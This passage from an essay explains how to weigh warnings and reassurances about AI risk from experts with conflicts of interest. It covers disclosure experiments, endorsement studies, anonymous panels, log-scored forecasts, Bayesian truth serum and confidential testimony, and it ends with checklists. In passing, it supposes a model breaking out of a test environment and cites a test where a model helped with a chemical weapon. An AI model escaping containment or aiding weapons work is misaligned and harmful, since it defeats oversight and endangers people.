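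Cain acknowledges that students tended to undervalue the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident. The increase in discounting after disclosure was also too small to rule out chance. Cain ran a second experiment with house prices, which students estimated more accurately. This time disclosure did produce statistically significant discounting, but advisers again inflated their advice most when they had to reveal their conflict.

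Even a clear warning may not help people ignore a number they have heard. Cain also describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high. Their answers still moved towards the suggestion, and the warnings made no significant difference. A legislator who hears a chief executive say "25%" may have the same trouble, which is a reason to write down an estimate beforehand.

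Later experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that the experiments with encouraging results often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Most real conflicts are subtler, because an adviser can be biased without knowing it.

Voters seem to be much better at judging how much to discount newspapers' endorsements. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Chiang and Knight (2011) estimated how likely each paper was to endorse the Democratic presidential candidate, then compared the voting intentions of people surveyed before and after the endorsement appeared. In the working-paper version, Knight and Chiang (2008) put the chance that the *New York Times* would endorse the Democrat in 2000 at 90%. Its endorsement of Al Gore moved less than 1% of its readers, while surprising endorsements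 from the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* each moved about 3%.

Their results suggest that readers discounted biased newspapers almost fully, though the evidence weakened somewhat when the economists allowed support for the candidates to follow a separate trend among each newspaper's readers. Newspaper readers have an advantage over the students with the coin jars because they can learn over many years which way a newspaper leans. Discounting is harder with AI. People disagree even about whether a lab employee gains more by warning or by reassuring, so a listener could easily discount in the wrong direction.

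A statement's strength can matter as much as the side it supports. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, show that perfectly rational voters can think better of a candidate after hearing something negative. A voter who expects a hostile source to use its worst material may find a mild criticism reassuring. Similarly, a listener who hears only a vague warning about AI from someone with a strong motive to frighten people might reasonably lower their estimate of the danger.

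### Ways to get franker answers

Discounting is a way to correct statements that are already distorted. Several methods try to get less distorted statements in the first place, but most work less well when there are only dozens of experts.

If the organisers of an anonymous panel ask the same experts the same questions every year, changes in the answers can't come from new wording or new respondents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* could serve as the first wave of such a panel. Between April and July 2026, the institute collected confidential answers from 111 national security experts, most of whom had worked on AI policy. Of these, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people by 2050. Many of the experts have spent their careers in government, so they probably share fewer errors with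 lab employees than another group of lab employees would. But the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the project.

Small panels are prone to large random errors. If 40% of 50 researchers call the risk high, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. For a change between two separate groups of 50, it is about 19 points, enough to hide a large shift in opinion. Following the same people reduces the error, but the organisers must then link each person's answers from year to year, which makes a promise of anonymity harder to believe. List experiments protect people better but are too imprecise for groups this small.

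Details about respondents can also identify them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on anonymous interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, and lists each participant's type of employer and job. Seven are listed as research scientists at frontier labs, which conceals them fairly well, but the only startup founder is easier to identify. Participants could review their quotations before publication, which reduces this risk but also lets cautious participants soften what they said.

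**Scored forecasts.** Organisers can ask forecasters for the probability of an event that will soon be settled, then reward accuracy. Under one common rule, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Kahn notes that she can expect the highest score only by reporting what she believes.

Suppose a researcher privately sees a 20% chance that a model will break out of a test environment by June. If she reports 20%, her expected log score is 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.8 × ln 0.8 = −0.50. It falls to −0.64 if she says 5% to sound calm and to −0.69 if she says 50% to sound alarmed.

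A good score will matter little to someone who could lose her job over the forecast, so organisers should keep individual answers anonymous. They should also avoid giving one large prize to the winner, because it would encourage bold guesses, as publicity does among economic forecasters. Lab employees' forecasts are harder to score fairly because they may know or even control when a model comes out. No scoring rule can reward a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the reward.

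Drazen Prelec, an economist at MIT, designed a scoring method called **Bayesian truth serum** for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose 40 of 100 researchers say they put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, but the researchers predicted, on average, that only 20% would say so. Each researcher who said "yes" gets ln(40 ÷ 20) = 0.69 points, and each who said "no" gets ln(60 ÷ 80) = −0.29. Researchers can also earn points for accurate predictions.

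The method relies on people who hold an opinion usually thinking it more common than other people do. A worried researcher expects her colleagues to underestimate how many people are worried, so she expects "yes" to be more common than they predict and has a reason to give that answer honestly. Prelec's proof requires a large group whose members start from the same assumptions. In a group of twelve, one answer shifts the result by 8 points, and colleagues who know each other's views may predict the answers so accurately that few are much more common than expected.

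Prelec and colleagues later used the same two questions to look for the correct answer. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know it is Harrisburg also know that others will get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predict, and the method picks this "surprisingly popular" answer even if most people said yes. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) also combines answers with predictions about other people's answers.

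For AI risk, this method could treat a view as better informed merely because people have hidden it. If worried researchers have kept quiet, their colleagues will underestimate how many of them there are, and worry will be surprisingly popular whether or not it is justified. The gap between predictions and answers would still be useful as a direct measure of pluralistic ignorance.

**Confidential testimony.** A legislative committee can question lab employees in private. Unlike a survey, this lets the committee ask follow-up questions, request documents and judge whether a witness has first-hand knowledge. Witnesses may also face legal penalties for lying, while anonymous sources who talk to reporters don't.

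But confidentiality protects a witness from her employer only if the employer can't guess who spoke. If only six people saw a test result, a senator who mentions it in public has nearly identified the source. Whistleblower law now protects reports to the authorities, which helps, but someone must first prove that the employer retaliated. Private testimony may also become public later, as happened to Federal Reserve officials who had believed that no outsider would read their words. The public can't check what a witness said in private, and a witness may exaggerate to impress the committee.

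Consulting a second adviser can make the first less truthful. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an adviser with similar aims, a better-informed but biased adviser, or both. In some cases the leader does best to leave out the like-minded adviser, because otherwise the informed one would stop telling the truth. If the informed adviser's bias is large enough, the leader should drop that adviser instead. A committee might reasonably apply this to lab employees, who know the most about unreleased models and have the most at stake.

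### When discounting becomes an excuse

A statement can be true even if the speaker has a motive for making it. A company can profit from warning about a real danger, and the people best placed to notice a problem with a new model usually work for the company that built it. Someone who dismisses every warning because the speaker owns shares will miss some well-informed ones.

The likelihood ratio is a partial answer to this objection. Even in the climate that rewards alarm, a warning has a ratio of 1.8, which raises the chance that the expert is worried from 50% to 64%. When an expert has a motive to warn, a warning should normally still raise one's estimate, but by less.

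The arithmetic also exposes a common way of cheating. In the climate that punishes alarm, 22.5% of experts warn and 77.5% stay silent. Weighting the two conclusions by how often they occur gives back the starting point:

22.5% × 89% + 77.5% × 39% = 50%

If a warning would lower a consistent listener's estimate of the risk, silence must raise it. Someone who dismisses a warning as marketing but finds silence reassuring lowers their estimate either way, so they had already made up their mind. Writing down beforehand how often an expert would give a warning if the risk were high, and how often if it were low, makes this harder.

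Discounting expert advice can also do harm when the advice is sound. *Biased advice*, a study of how laypeople use experts, found that disclosing a conflict of interest may hurt laypeople in most situations where the adviser wasn't actually biased, apparently because they discount good advice. Access to an unbiased adviser helped them most, but they were poor judges of when they needed one.

The speaker's motives matter less when listeners can examine the evidence directly. If Anthropic publishes a test in which a model helped with a chemical weapon, an outside laboratory can repeat the test, and readers can judge the result without knowing whether Dario Amodei wants to sell shares. Motives still affect which tests a company chooses to publish. Reassuring claims deserve the same scrutiny, since a company also has a commercial interest in saying its model is safe.

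Sometimes the discount doesn't affect the decision. Suppose a government would require outside audits if the chance of a catastrophe were 1% or more. An official who cuts an expert's estimate from 10% to 2% because of where the expert works should still require the audits.

### Two checklists

For a forecaster:

1. Write down your own estimate before hearing the expert's, along with how often worried and unworried people in that position would say such a thing now.

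2. Update on what the expert believes, then separately on whether such experts tend to be right.

3. Check what the same person said last year, and count only what has changed.

4. Group signers by employer and by source of evidence before counting them.

5. Compare the statement with anonymous answers to a question with the same wording.

For a policymaker:

1. Ask what the speaker would lose by saying the opposite.

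2. Don't treat silence as reassurance when speaking is costly.

3. Ask for the test results behind a claim, in private if necessary, and have someone without a stake in the company examine them.

4. Fund a repeated anonymous survey before the next change of government, so that there is a "before" to compare with.

5. Work out which precautions would still be worth taking if the discounted estimate were correct.
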